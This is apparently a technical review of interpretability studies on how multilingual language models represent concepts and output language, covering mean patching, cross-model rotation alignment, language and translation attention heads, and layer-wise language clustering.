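Dumas and colleagues' claim that the improvement makes sense only under independence is too strong. In the table's example of binding, two languages use the same numbers in conflicting ways, but a real latent has thousands of numbers, so under binding each language could instead have its own directions.

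Suppose the five latents for BOOK have equal length and lie at right angles to one another. Their average then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.45, with each of them. Since the model rescales latents before each layer processes them, all five versions of BOOK would still be fairly prominent. A German-to-Chinese routine could use the German version and a Russian-to-Chinese routine the Russian one. Both would raise the probability of 书, and their errors would partly cancel. Averaging could therefore produce a majority vote even if concepts are bound to particular languages.

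This would require several routines to respond at once to a prompt whose demonstrations ask only for French-to-Chinese translation. The model would also need to have learned those routines, and EuroLLM provides better evidence on this than Llama 2. Körner and colleagues applied mean patching to 26 checkpoints saved during EuroLLM's training. For the first 90% of training, the translated texts in the data mostly paired some language with English. Only the last 10% included texts aligned across other languages.

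Averages over non-English languages nevertheless worked early in training. At checkpoints throughout training, accuracy for the donor concept was comparable to or better than accuracy for ordinary translation of the same concept in most language pairs. The donors included Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese, and the recipients' output languages included Russian and Chinese. Such a small model had probably not learned a separate routine for translating Estonian into Chinese that early. It is much more likely that each language feeds into a common space, even if that space is biased towards English.

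### Chinese among the donors

In the main experiment, Chinese is both one of the five input languages and the recipient's output language. The Chinese donor latent comes from the word 书, which is also the answer that counts as a success. Copying 书 from the average could therefore contribute to the model's success, even without any shared concept. This could also explain why the average did better than the single donor, which was German.

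The replications in other models have the same problem because they use the same donor languages and the same French-to-Chinese recipient. Dumas and colleagues also repeated mean patching for several other languages, but those tests help only where the recipient's output language is missing from the donors' input languages. The Hindi example in *RomanLens* also used several donors, so success is at least not limited to Chinese answers.

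Körner and colleagues ran the cleaner test, excluding English and both languages of the recipient prompt from the donors. For a French-to-English recipient, this leaves Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese, which form 42 donor pairs. Averaging still worked when the output language was English or Russian, even though no donor contained the answer.

Cantonese remained among the donor languages when the output language was Chinese, and many nouns are written the same or nearly the same in both. Patching improved accuracy more for Chinese than for Russian. Körner and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese, which has a larger share of the training data, is better aligned with the shared space. Help from Cantonese would also make the gain larger for Chinese, so the Russian results are safer to rely on.

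### One strong language or many?

An average can also work well because of a single donor language. If Spanish donors alone worked very well and the others added little, the average could beat a German donor without any majority vote. A fair test compares the average with the best single donor, not with one picked in advance. Leaving out one donor language at a time would also help, because under the majority-vote explanation no single omission should matter much.

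Körner and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Besides the average, they tried two kinds of single donor:

| Donor | Accuracy in EuroLLM |
|---|---|
| Average over languages, without English | similar to or better than ordinary translation for most pairs |
| English prompt that only repeats the English word | best early in training when the output is English; equal to or worse than the average when it is Chinese or Russian |
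| Same language pair as the recipient | similar to or worse than ordinary translation |

English makes up between a third and a half of EuroLLM's training data, so it should be a strong donor. But it did no better than the average over languages for Chinese and Russian answers, which counts against the idea that a single well-represented language accounts for the average's effect. However, English was not part of the average, and the comparison does not test the languages in the average individually, such as Spanish alone for a Russian answer.

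The last row shows how patching itself affects accuracy. When donor and recipient use the same two languages, the copied latent should be as good as the original, yet accuracy often fell, especially in languages with little training data. Körner and colleagues infer that the recipient prompt still interferes. An averaged latent that matches the accuracy of ordinary translation has therefore made up for some loss from patching.

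However, for Chinese and Russian answers, patching never did better than the model's own translation from English. Averages help most when the model handles the input word poorly, as in Swahili, because the patch replaces that word's latents with ones from languages the model handles better. Whether averaging improves translation therefore depends on the input language or donor it is compared with.

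How English donors compare with the average also depends on the model. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on an English corpus that probably contains a little foreign text by accident, English donors generally did better than the average, particularly early in training. The difference was much smaller in the multilingual Apertus 8B. The average was also usable in OLMo-2 and improved during training, whereas in Apertus it worked from the earliest available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens.

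### Writing a definition from an average

Producing a single correct Chinese word is a weak test of meaning, so Dumas and colleagues tested whether a model can write a definition from an averaged latent. The recipient prompt lists words with their definitions, such as "apple" followed by "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ends with an undefined word. They replaced the latents at that word's last token, at all layers, with averaged latents for a different concept and let the model write the definition.

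They took the averages from two sources. One was translation prompts like those above, and the other was definition prompts in several languages. A model that separates concepts from tasks should be able to use both. They compared the resulting definitions with four baselines:

- a definition from BabelNet;
- the model's own definition when the prompt contains the right word in the right language;
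- its definition when the prompt contains the right word in one of the donor languages, with no patch;
- the word itself, repeated in place of a definition.

A separate language model turned each definition into a vector, and the score was its similarity to the average vector of BabelNet's definitions for the concept. For comparison, the researchers also measured the similarity to definitions of other concepts. In Llama 2 7B, the patched definitions scored about as high as, or slightly higher than, the model's own definitions for the right word. Averages from translation prompts and definition prompts did about equally well. Aya 23 8B and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B showed the same trends.

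This is further evidence against binding, because the recipient prompt contains no translation task, so a routine for a pair of languages would not apply. The model also has to produce several facts about the concept, not only a matching word. It could still recover a word first, for example in English, and then define it.

The strength of the test also depends on the choice of languages. It is strongest for definitions in English, where the translation donors had German, Dutch, Chinese and Russian as input languages, so the model had to write in a language that none of the donor words came from. Definitions in Chinese used the same donors, which include Chinese words. For definitions in French, all the translation donors had English as the input language. Their latents therefore come from the same English word each time, with demonstrations in different output languages, and averaging them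 is closer to the control with varied contexts than to an average over languages. The French definitions made from definition prompts avoid this problem because the donor words were Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish.

The score measures overall similarity of meaning, so it can miss errors of detail. A definition of a lemon as a round yellow fruit would probably score well, although it fits a grapefruit better. Dumas and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to BabelNet's definitions, but they gave this measure less weight because it made coarser distinctions and depended more on sentence structure.

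### Partly shared concepts

The two hypotheses are extremes, and intermediate ones are also plausible. A model might represent BOOK with a core shared across languages plus a component specific to each language. Averaging would preserve the core and blur the language-specific components, and the patch would still succeed if the core distinguished books from lemons. Success therefore does not rule out language-specific components.

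Körner and colleagues had native speakers label EuroLLM's answers after patching. More answers were partly right than plainly wrong, such as "drink" for LIQUOR, "dress" for SKIRT and "actress" for ACTOR. Answers were more often too general than too specific, as "honeybee" is for INSECT. The averages seem to identify the approximate meaning more reliably than the exact concept.

How well a concept is shared across languages also depends on how common it is. When the output language was English, patching almost always worked for the most frequent words but almost never for some rare ones. When the input language was French or Spanish, patching produced more errors than ordinary translation for the rarest concepts. A rare concept may have decent representations in French and Polish that have little in common.

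The labels also affect how to interpret the gains. Without patching, EuroLLM translated the French word "avocat" as "avocado", and with the averaged latents for ATTORNEY it wrote "attorney". It also copied "tour" unchanged into English, but wrote "tower" after patching. In both cases, words from several other languages clarify which meaning is intended, which is different from giving the model a better representation of the concept. Some of the improvement in Llama 2 may have the same cause, since the control with varied contexts always used the same German word and could not have resolved an ambiguity in it.

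The latents in these cases also contain language-specific information. For example, the latent at "avocat" contains traces of both meanings, a combination that comes from the French word rather than from a shared concept. Averaging over languages removes such information, so mean patching is poorly suited to measuring how much of it single latents contain.

The choice of picturable nouns makes full sharing even more likely, since most languages have close equivalents for them. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods, as the kind of concept they did not study. Mean patching would hardly work for it, because other languages have no equivalent words to average over and there is no single correct answer to score. The definition prompt is more promising, since a researcher could copy the latent from the German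 word into an English prompt and see whether the model describes the feeling or only a lonely forest.

### Models that never shared a language

Training one model on many languages is the obvious source of a shared space, but there may be others. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) looked for common structure between models that had each learned a single language. They mainly used Goldfish, a family of small, separately trained models, each with its own vocabulary and training text. The nine main models have 125 million parameters and 12 layers each. A check of their non-English training texts found that at most 0.1% of lines were in English.

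The researchers collected latents for about 5,000 translated sentence pairs per pair of languages. They then looked for the rotation (or reflection) that brings one model's latents closest to the other's:

$$W^{*} = \underset{W^{\top}W = I}{\arg\min}\; \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $X$ is the latent of a sentence in one model, and the same row of $Y$ is the latent of its translation in the other. The condition $W^{\top}W = I$ lets the map rotate the space but not stretch it, so it preserves the distances and angles between latents. For 88.7% of sentences not used to fit the rotation, the nearest latent in the other model was that of the correct translation, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Maps that could also stretch the space reached only about 81%.

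Wu, Conneau and colleagues had already aligned separately trained BERT models with a linear map. Zhou and colleagues added a test of whether the receiving model can use the mapped latents. They gave the English model a sentence such as "The capital of France is", rotated the latents at the country's name, and substituted them for the latents at another country's name in a French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model. They counted a patch as successful if it raised the probability of the donor country's capital.

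| Latents patched in | Success rate across the five languages |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 76–98% |
| From the English model, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random, with the same statistics as the English latents | about 50% |
| From the English model, not rotated | below 50% |

The rotation came from whole sentences, most of them unrelated to capitals, so its success on single country names is impressive. The figures show less than the claim that patching "flips" the prediction, because the probability of Paris can rise while Berlin remains the model's answer. A stricter score would require Paris to gain more than Berlin. Zhou and colleagues used that comparison to reject one of the more flexible maps, which raised the probability of both capitals and often favoured the wrong one. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to show the effect most clearly. With the start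 fixed at layer 2, the German figure falls from 85% to 80%.

Six other kinds of fact gave weaker results between English and German. For the continent of a country, rotated latents succeeded in 53% of cases and random ones in 5%. For the composers of musical works, the figures were 79% and 64%, but the difference could be chance because there were only 56 pairs.

*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, an earlier abstract on Goldfish models, reports that latents steer another model's predictions in the right direction even without a fitted map. The below-chance result for unrotated latents contradicts this, at least for capitals. The below-chance result is also more expected, since nothing in separate training would make two models assign the same direction to FRANCE.

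The bound model in the three-number example has this structure. Swapping the first two numbers of every Spanish latent and reversing the sign of the third gives the German latents and preserves all distances. The two languages have the same geometry, even though their averages are useless. Finding a rotation that aligns two languages therefore doesn't rule out binding. Only a test that uses the latents unchanged, such as mean patching, can show that a model stores both languages in the same directions.

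This suggests that sharing across languages has two sources. Languages describe much the same world, and models that learn them separately arrive at similar arrangements of concepts. The similarity grows with more training text and is greater for languages with similar grammar. Joint training seems to align these arrangements along common directions, since multilingual models can use averages without a fitted rotation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the sharing in multilingual models comes from independent convergence. Their experiments show that convergence can happen without joint training, but do not measure how much it contributes when a model learns many languages at once.

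## Which attention heads and features carry language and which carry meaning

Patching a whole latent can show that the output language has reached the last position by layer 12, but not which parts of the model brought it there. Only attention moves information between positions, so attention heads are the natural place to look. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Each head computes its own vector, and the layer adds the sum of these vectors to the residual stream, so a researcher can change one head's contribution and leave the others as they were. If different heads supply the output language and the concept, the two are separated by component as well as by the order in which they appear.

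Todd and colleagues identified the heads behind function vectors by ranking them on how much each head's average output from intact prompts improved the answer to a corrupted prompt. Some heads will rank highest even if none has a special role, so researchers also test the top heads by adding their outputs to a run that lacks a property, such as a consistent output language, and by removing those heads from a run that has it. Removing them should do more damage than removing random heads.

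### Separating the output language from the task

The shuffled prompts of Todd and colleagues can miss heads that signal only the output language. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of corrupted prompt to avoid this problem. The clean prompt has five example sentences with translations, then a new sentence to translate, with no instruction or language names.

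In the first corrupted prompt, the five translations are correct but in various wrong languages, so the prompt still indicates that the task is translation but not which language to translate into. In the second, the answers are in the right language but are unrelated to the sentences they follow. "Language heads" are those that raise the log-probability of the correct next token in the first prompt, and "translation heads" are those that raise it in the second. A head's score is the size of this increase, so a score of 0.7 means that the head roughly doubles the token's probability.

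A sentence has many tokens, so the researchers also had to choose where to patch. They fed the model the reference translation token by token and patched at the position where predictions from the clean and corrupted prompts differed most. The choice had little effect on the ranking of heads. In Gemma 3 4B, patching before the first token of the answer, as in word translation, gave the same top two language heads.

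Lasnier and colleagues tested Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and smaller Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. They used sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in over 200 languages. For Gemma 3 12B, they covered 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back. Only five to ten heads, fewer than 1% of the total, stood out, and they were largely the same in every direction.

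The two groups of heads had little in common. Lasnier and colleagues compared the top 5% of each using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared members by the number of members in either set. It was 0.13. In a model with about 1,000 heads, each set has 50 members, and if $x$ heads belong to both,

$$\frac{x}{100 - x} = 0.13, \qquad x \approx 11.5$$

So 11 or 12 of the 50 language heads, nearly a quarter, are also translation heads. The groups are mostly separate, but two random sets of this size would share only two or three heads. The extra overlap may occur because some heads help with anything the examples demonstrate.

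### Adding and removing the heads

To test the heads, Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B a single sentence, with no examples or request for a translation. At every generated token, they added the average outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of translation heads. The model then translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. It scored 34.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, compared with 37.5 for a prompt with five examples.

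Neither set of heads was enough alone. Lasnier and colleagues illustrate this with five English-to-French examples. With only the translation heads, the model preserved the meaning in all five but wrote two answers in Chinese and one in Spanish. With only the language heads, it always wrote French, but two answers consisted of the single word "Vrai" (true). The other three were good translations, so the division is less strict than the labels suggest. An English sentence and a push towards French may sometimes be enough to make the model translate.

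The vectors from translation heads also worked in other translation directions. Combining the language vectors for one direction with the translation vectors from another reduced quality only slightly, except with Wolof, which the model handles badly. Vectors from the top translation head had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 across directions, while those from the top language head were similar mainly when the output language was the same.

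The vector from Gemma 3 4B's top language head decoded to the tokens "French" and "Quebec" for French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. Todd and colleagues' earlier English–French vector decoded to nonsense. At least in this model, an output-language signal may therefore be readable as words once a researcher isolates it from the translation task.

Translation heads carry an instruction to write an equivalent sentence, not the meaning of the sentence being translated. Both corrupted prompts leave that sentence intact, and the patch uses an average over many sentences, so patching in a head that carried the content of one sentence would not help. The study separates the output language from the operation of translating, but does not show which heads carry the concept.

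Lasnier and colleagues then removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, this time with a prompt that named both languages. Without the top 1% of language heads, Gemma 3 12B could no longer stay in the target language when translating from English. One answer began in French, switched to Spanish for "carbon dioxide" and ended in English. Removing translation heads lowered translation quality more gradually, with the model repeating the source text or translating it badly.

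When the output language was English, the pattern reversed. The model kept writing English whichever heads were missing, but removing the translation heads ruined the translations. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that English is the default and that the model needs the language heads to override it. Gandikota and colleagues' picture experiments also pointed to English as the default.

Zeroing these heads can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to language, because later layers may never receive a zero from them in normal use. Removing the same number of random heads did much less harm, but most heads in a random sample from the whole model matter little for anything. A stricter control draws the random heads from the same layers and replaces head outputs with their averages instead of zeros.

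### Heads that bring in the sentence

To find heads that carry content, a researcher has to change the sentence while keeping the task and both languages fixed. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) did this in Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23-8B in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*. They propose that models translate by converting a sentence into internal features that also serve other tasks, then generating text in the output language from those features.

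They took a reference translation $r$ and compared its probability after the sentence it translates with its probability after a different sentence:

$$M = \log p(r \mid \text{matching source}) - \log p(r \mid \text{other source})$$

A head's effect is the part of $M$ that depends on the head's output at the last position of the prompt. Testing every head separately would take too long, so the effects were estimated from the gradient of $M$, which covers all heads in a few passes through the model. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the head's output.

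With eight languages, there were 56 directions, and the researchers used 100 examples for each. They also ran three control tasks to check that the heads respond to a correct translation and not to any change of sentence. The strongest head in Llama, in layer 13, had these average effects:

| Task | Effect |
|---|---|
| Translation, reference matches one of the sources | 1.08 |
| Translation, reference matches neither source | 0.20 |
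| Copying a sentence in the same language | 0.14 |
| Same language, reference matches neither source | 0.05 |

The strongest heads were nearly the same in every translation direction. Nine of the top ten in Llama ranked among the 30 strongest in all 56 directions, and the tenth did in 55. Most also kept the same sign, so a head that favoured the correct translation from German into Turkish generally also favoured it from Hindi into Spanish.

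This makes it unlikely that each language pair has its own set of heads, although the binding hypothesis might lead us to expect that. But languages could share heads without sharing a representation. A head that moves whatever the model has stored about the source sentence would rank highly in every translation direction, even if it moved a German representation in one case and a Turkish one in another.

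Brinton and colleagues then tested whether the heads also matter outside translation. For each output language, they selected the ten heads that most favoured correct translations and replaced their outputs with averages. This lowered BLEU about twice as much as doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers. It also made the model worse at distinguishing the right answer from a wrong one on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in many languages, and the effect was again larger than with random heads.

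The grammar test was much less convincing. It used MultiBLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, and measured how strongly the model preferred the grammatical version. In Llama, removing the translation-relevant heads reduced this preference by 0.092 on average, from a baseline of 8.64, while removing random heads from the same layers reduced it by 0.069. In Aya, removing random heads reduced it more than removing the translation-relevant ones did (0.045 versus 0.026).

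Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is no larger than in the control. They rely instead on its consistency, since removing the selected heads weakened the preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages in both models. But removing random heads weakened it in seven of eight languages in each model, so this consistency barely distinguishes the selected heads. The heads that worked against correct translations provide better evidence of reuse. Removing them strengthened the preference in all eight languages, by 0.179 on average in Llama, while removing random heads from the same layers hardly changed it.

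The control results are also in some tension with the hypothesis that the heads are not specific to translation, because the heads matter far more for translation than for copying. Copying may be a poor comparison, since a model can repeat a sentence without using its meaning. Asking for a paraphrase in the same language would require the model to use the meaning without changing the language.

Their remaining evidence is that, across 24 languages, the average quality for each source language and each output language together explained 93% of the variance in Llama's BLEU scores and 88% in Aya's. If routines for particular language pairs mattered a great deal, more pairs should have scored well above or below what these averages predict. However, separate routines could give the same result if their quality depended only on how much text the model had seen in each language.

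Brinton and colleagues also trained Llama further on Xhosa, a language it knew poorly. Training on mostly Xhosa text without translations raised BLEU from Xhosa into English from 16.8 to 24.8, almost exactly as much as training on translated pairs. From English into Xhosa, the gain was less than half as large. BLEU rose from 1.4 to 2.5, compared with 4.3 after training on translated pairs. Learning to read a language thus seems enough to connect it to English, as a shared space would allow, but translated pairs still helped Llama write Xhosa.

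### Do the layers support the language-first order?

Neither study directly compares language heads with content heads in the same model. Combining them with the earlier swaps gives a partial picture:

| Model | Operation (translate) | Output language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | heads in layers 9, 12, 12 and 15 | heads in layers 12, 14, 16 and 30; swap from layer 12 | swap from about layer 16 |
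| Gemma 3 4B | not compared | top heads in layers 17 and 24; swap from layer 16 (English) or 24 (others) | swap from layer 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not compared | swap from layer 13 (English) or 24 (others) | heads in layers 13–14; swap from layer 14 |

The heads listed for Llama 2 7B are only those that other groups had already found important for translation, not the full ranking. Lasnier and colleagues classified them for English to Chinese. The translation heads begin in slightly earlier layers than the language heads, but the two groups overlap. This is consistent with the operation appearing first and the output language soon after, as in factual recall. Neither group carries the concept, so their order cannot confirm that the language appears before the concept.

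The head in layer 30 shows that the model keeps adding language information long after the boundary in the swap experiment, but it does not restore Chinese after a swap at layer 14. Its effect must either be too weak to override the signal already in the latent or depend on that signal.

The result for Gemma 3 4B is evidence against a simple order in which language comes before meaning. One of its two strongest language heads for English to French is in layer 24, where Qian and Scherrer found that non-English output languages take effect, and well after the content arrives. This head could explain their late boundary. But the other head is in layer 17, so there may be an early language signal and a later one that makes the model act on it. The layer of a strong head shows where the model adds something useful, which may not be where the information first appears.

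In Llama 3.1 8B, the content heads are close to the layer where Qian and Scherrer found the content. The obvious next test would be to search for language heads in the same model with the same prompts. The two sets of heads would still need a timing experiment, since heads in neighbouring layers can depend on each other.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Features offer another way to separate these parts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward networks from a small number of active features. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, and replaced one group at a time:

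| Part replaced | Where the features are active | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| "opposite" with "synonym" | last position, middle layers | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "small" with "hot" | the word itself, early layers | an opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| the prompt's language with another | last position, first few layers | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

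The replacement features for the operation and the word came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is the kind of transfer test that the definition of a language-agnostic representation requires, and it changes the operation and the concept separately. However, to change the operation, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their natural strength, which suggests that these features capture only part of the mechanism.

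At the last position, the language features appear before the features for "opposite". This order may not mean that the model determines the output language first, because the whole prompt is in one language and the language features may only show that the model has recognised it. Some of them mark an opening quotation mark in text of a particular language, such as French. Separating recognition of the input language from selection of the output language would require a translation prompt, where the two languages differ.

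The shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. Answers in those languages depended more on further features for saying a particular word in a particular language. This fits the finding that models default to English when researchers remove language heads.

The researchers also measured feature overlap with the Jaccard index, dividing the number of features active for both a paragraph and its translation by the number active for either. Compared with unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the model. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for Chinese paired with English or French.

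*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also finds shared representations, but changes the output language through a small set of frequently active features in the final layers. Language features can evidently influence the answer in both early and final layers, so finding one does not establish the layer at which the model chooses its language.

These results all depend on the dictionary of features. A larger dictionary, or one trained on different text, could divide the same computation differently, for example by splitting one shared "opposite" feature into several. Dictionaries are also incomplete, as were the autoencoders that Qian and Scherrer used on Llama. In the French example, the "opposite" features influence "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend, and Anthropic's method could not trace that part of the influence.

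### Single neurons and backup heads

Researchers can avoid learned dictionaries by studying neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) identified neurons whose activity correlates with one language and set them to their typical values for that language. The models then wrote in that language more often, even without a prompt asking for it. For some languages, changing only the 1,000 neurons most strongly associated with the language, or only the 1,000 at the opposite end of the ranking, was not enough. The language signal therefore includes both neurons that are active in that language and neurons that are normally quiet in it.

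Neurons may also explain why a model sometimes switches language in the middle of an answer. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* describes one process that maintains the output language and another that represents meaning across languages. Switches tend to happen when the meaning process becomes too strong and weakens control over the language. Fine-tuning a very small set of language-related neurons reduced the switching. This result supports the idea that models control language and meaning separately, but it also shows that the two processes can interfere with each other.

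Removing components one at a time can make them look more specialized than they are. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, removed single heads from the later layers of Aya-23-8B and tested the model on 500 questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi. Some heads affected only English, some only Hindi, some both and some neither. The study tested hundreds of heads without estimating how much scores vary by chance, so many of these differences could be noise. The test also measures whether the model answers correctly in a language, not whether a head carries information about which language to use.

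Removing a head can also produce the opposite error, where the head seems unimportant although the model normally relies on it. Naufil notes that this can happen because some heads may be backups that become active only after others are gone. Removing groups of heads makes this error less likely but does not rule it out, since the backup may lie outside the group. For instance, when Gandikota and colleagues removed the language heads they had identified, Chinese answers stayed in Chinese. Patching into a corrupted prompt is less prone to this problem because the backup heads also lack the missing information.

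## Whether language identity disappears in the middle layers

The logit lens and feature dictionaries both suggest that a multilingual model's first layers process the input language, its middle layers represent meaning in a form that isn't specific to any language, and its last layers produce the output language.

Taken literally, the claim that language identity disappears means that middle-layer latents no longer contain information about the text's language. Representations can be language-agnostic, as defined earlier, even if this claim is false. Finding language information in the middle layers would therefore refute the claim, but not necessarily the existence of shared concepts.

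### Which latent, and which language

Researchers use centroids, classifiers and steering to test whether language identity disappears in the middle layers. A centroid is the average latent of many texts in one language, and researchers check whether a new text's latent lies closest to the centroid of its own language. Centroids and classifiers show only whether language identity can be read from the latents, while steering can also show whether it affects the output.

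The results also depend on which latents the researcher uses. Mean pooling, a common choice, averages the latents across all tokens of a sentence. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) gives later tokens more weight, so in a ten-token sentence the last token counts ten times as much as the first. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) picks one random token from each sentence. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) compares several pooling methods at the first, middle and last layers.

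Pooling makes a weak language signal much easier to detect. Suppose the average latents of two languages each lie at a distance $\delta$ from the boundary between them, and single tokens scatter around their language's average with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the scatter is normal, the share of tokens on the correct side is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(\delta / \sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0.5\sigma$, a single token reveals its language only 69% of the time. Averaging 25 independent tokens divides the scatter by 5, which raises the accuracy to $\Phi(2.5)$, or 99.4%. Tokens in a real sentence are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. Pooling also dilutes the concepts of individual words, because "lemon" contributes only one token to the average while the language is the same throughout.

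Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained classifiers to identify the language of English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences from the final token's vector. Before the first layer, average accuracy in their six models was 18–20%, no better than guessing among five languages. After one layer it was 93–99.8%. The final token's starting vector evidently held no information about the language, so attention in the first layer must have brought that information to it.

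Language identity mostly stayed readable in later layers. Kim and Lee give an average accuracy of 99.8% in their introduction, but their detailed results show averages over all layers of 85.5% to 96.2%, depending on the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy for Chinese fell from 97% after the first layer to 59% after the last.

These classifiers cannot distinguish input language from output language, because the two are the same in ordinary text. A latent in a French text might reflect the French words already read, a signal to continue in French, or both. Dumas and colleagues used translation prompts, where the two languages differ, and found that the output language took effect at the last position of Llama 2 7B only from about layer 12. The models and prompts differ, but the results are compatible if information about the input language appears early and the signal for the output language appears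 later.

### Clusters in every layer of a small model

Martins and Dunn (2026) challenge the strong claim most directly, in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* They studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and latents of 2,048 numbers. They mainly used 400,000 sentences from Europarl (European Parliament proceedings), each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They mean-pooled each sentence, computed a centroid for each language at each layer, and measured the distance from every sentence to the three centroids.

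At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98–99% of sentences lay closest to the centroid of their own language. The sentences are translations of one another, so a latent that contained only their content would be equally close to all three centroids. The clusters overlapped more at layer 8 than at layer 16, and Spanish lay much closer to Portuguese than to French. When Martins and Dunn repeated the test on TED talks, at least 92% of sentences lay closest to their own language at every layer. In both collections, this share was lowest at layers 2 and 3, not in the middle of the model.

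They also trained a classifier on a separate collection of about a million sentences in 200 languages. Its macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each language and weights all languages equally, was 0.91 at layer 1 and between 0.88 and 0.91 at every other layer. Hindi scored only 0.74–0.77 because the classifier confused it with other languages in the same script. Thai, the only language in the collection written in the Thai script, scored almost perfectly.

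This rules out the strong claim for this model. The high score at layer 1 also suggests that much of the language information comes from the starting vectors, since the vector for a Portuguese word already indicates Portuguese. Because layers only add to the residual stream, that information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A classifier can therefore still detect the language at layer 8 even if the model doesn't use it there. Training the same classifier on the averaged starting vectors would show how much the layers contribute beyond spelling.

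Martins and Dunn describe language as the major factor organizing the latents. The clustering scores cannot establish this, since a small but consistent difference is enough to produce them. In the earlier formula for accuracy, a score of 98% between two languages requires $\delta \approx 2.05\sigma$, so language contributes a variance of $\delta^2 \approx 4.2\sigma^2$. If content varied by $\sigma^2$ in each of the 2,048 directions, language would account for

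$$\frac{4.2}{2048 + 4.2} \approx 0.2\%$$

of the total variance. If content varied in only 100 directions, the share would be about 4%. Real latents are less tidy, but a near-perfect score is clearly possible when most of a latent concerns something else. To compare the two influences, a researcher could measure how much of the variance language explains and how much the sentence's content explains.

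They are more cautious about concepts and do not rule out language-agnostic ones in the middle layers. They suggest that every layer contains language identity, but some express it more strongly than others. They tested only one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

### Sentences that fit two languages

Sentences may cluster by language only because the languages use different words, so Martins and Dunn also collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). Native speakers of both languages checked the sentences. If the model treated such a sentence as ambiguous, the sentence's latent should lie between the two clusters.

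The sentences do tend to lie between the clusters, but which one they are closer to changes from layer to layer:

| Layer | Closest to Portuguese | Closest to Spanish | Closest to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 8 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 11 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 32% | 68% |

Martins and Dunn conclude that the model leans towards Spanish from layer 4 onwards. Most layers fit this, but layer 8 does not, and the results for the last layers cast doubt on the method. At layer 15, every sentence is closest to French, though none of them could be French. The same happens when a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence comes before them.

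The centroids come from parliamentary speeches, but the test sentences are short news sentences, so sentence length or style could affect the distances as much as language does. Centroids from short news sentences would be a fairer reference.

The priming test is more informative because it keeps the words fixed. Martins and Dunn placed an unambiguous Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each ambiguous one, then averaged the latents of the ambiguous sentence only. Its tokens are always the same, so any difference between conditions must have come from the preceding sentence through attention.

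The representations of the ambiguous sentences shifted towards the language of the sentence before them. The shift was largest for French, followed by Portuguese and then Spanish. In many early and middle layers, the shifts towards Portuguese and French were concentrated in the 100 latent dimensions that best distinguish the three languages. The model therefore carries the language of the context over to words that do not reveal it, so the middle layers contain more than leftover traces of spelling.

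The larger shift for Portuguese may not confirm a preference for Spanish. In the published examples, the Portuguese prime means "I informed him about this yesterday", while the Spanish and French ones mean "there's no way out". The Portuguese sentence is also longer. Either difference could have moved the latents further. Using translations of a single sentence would avoid this problem.

Martins and Dunn also take the smaller shifts in the first and last layers as a sign that these layers hold more language-specific information. A simpler explanation for the first layer is that attention has had only one chance to bring anything over from the prime.

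### Why another study finds language mainly in later layers

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the output language in 32 languages, seems to contradict these results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, it places language-specific information mainly in layers 16 to 32. Four measurements point that way:

- The average latents of different languages became steadily less similar with depth, and were least similar in layers 22 to 32.
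- Classifiers that separate one language from the others exceeded 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards.
- Neurons active mainly in one language were most common in layers 24 to 28.
- The Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between languages with the scatter within each, peaked in the late layers.

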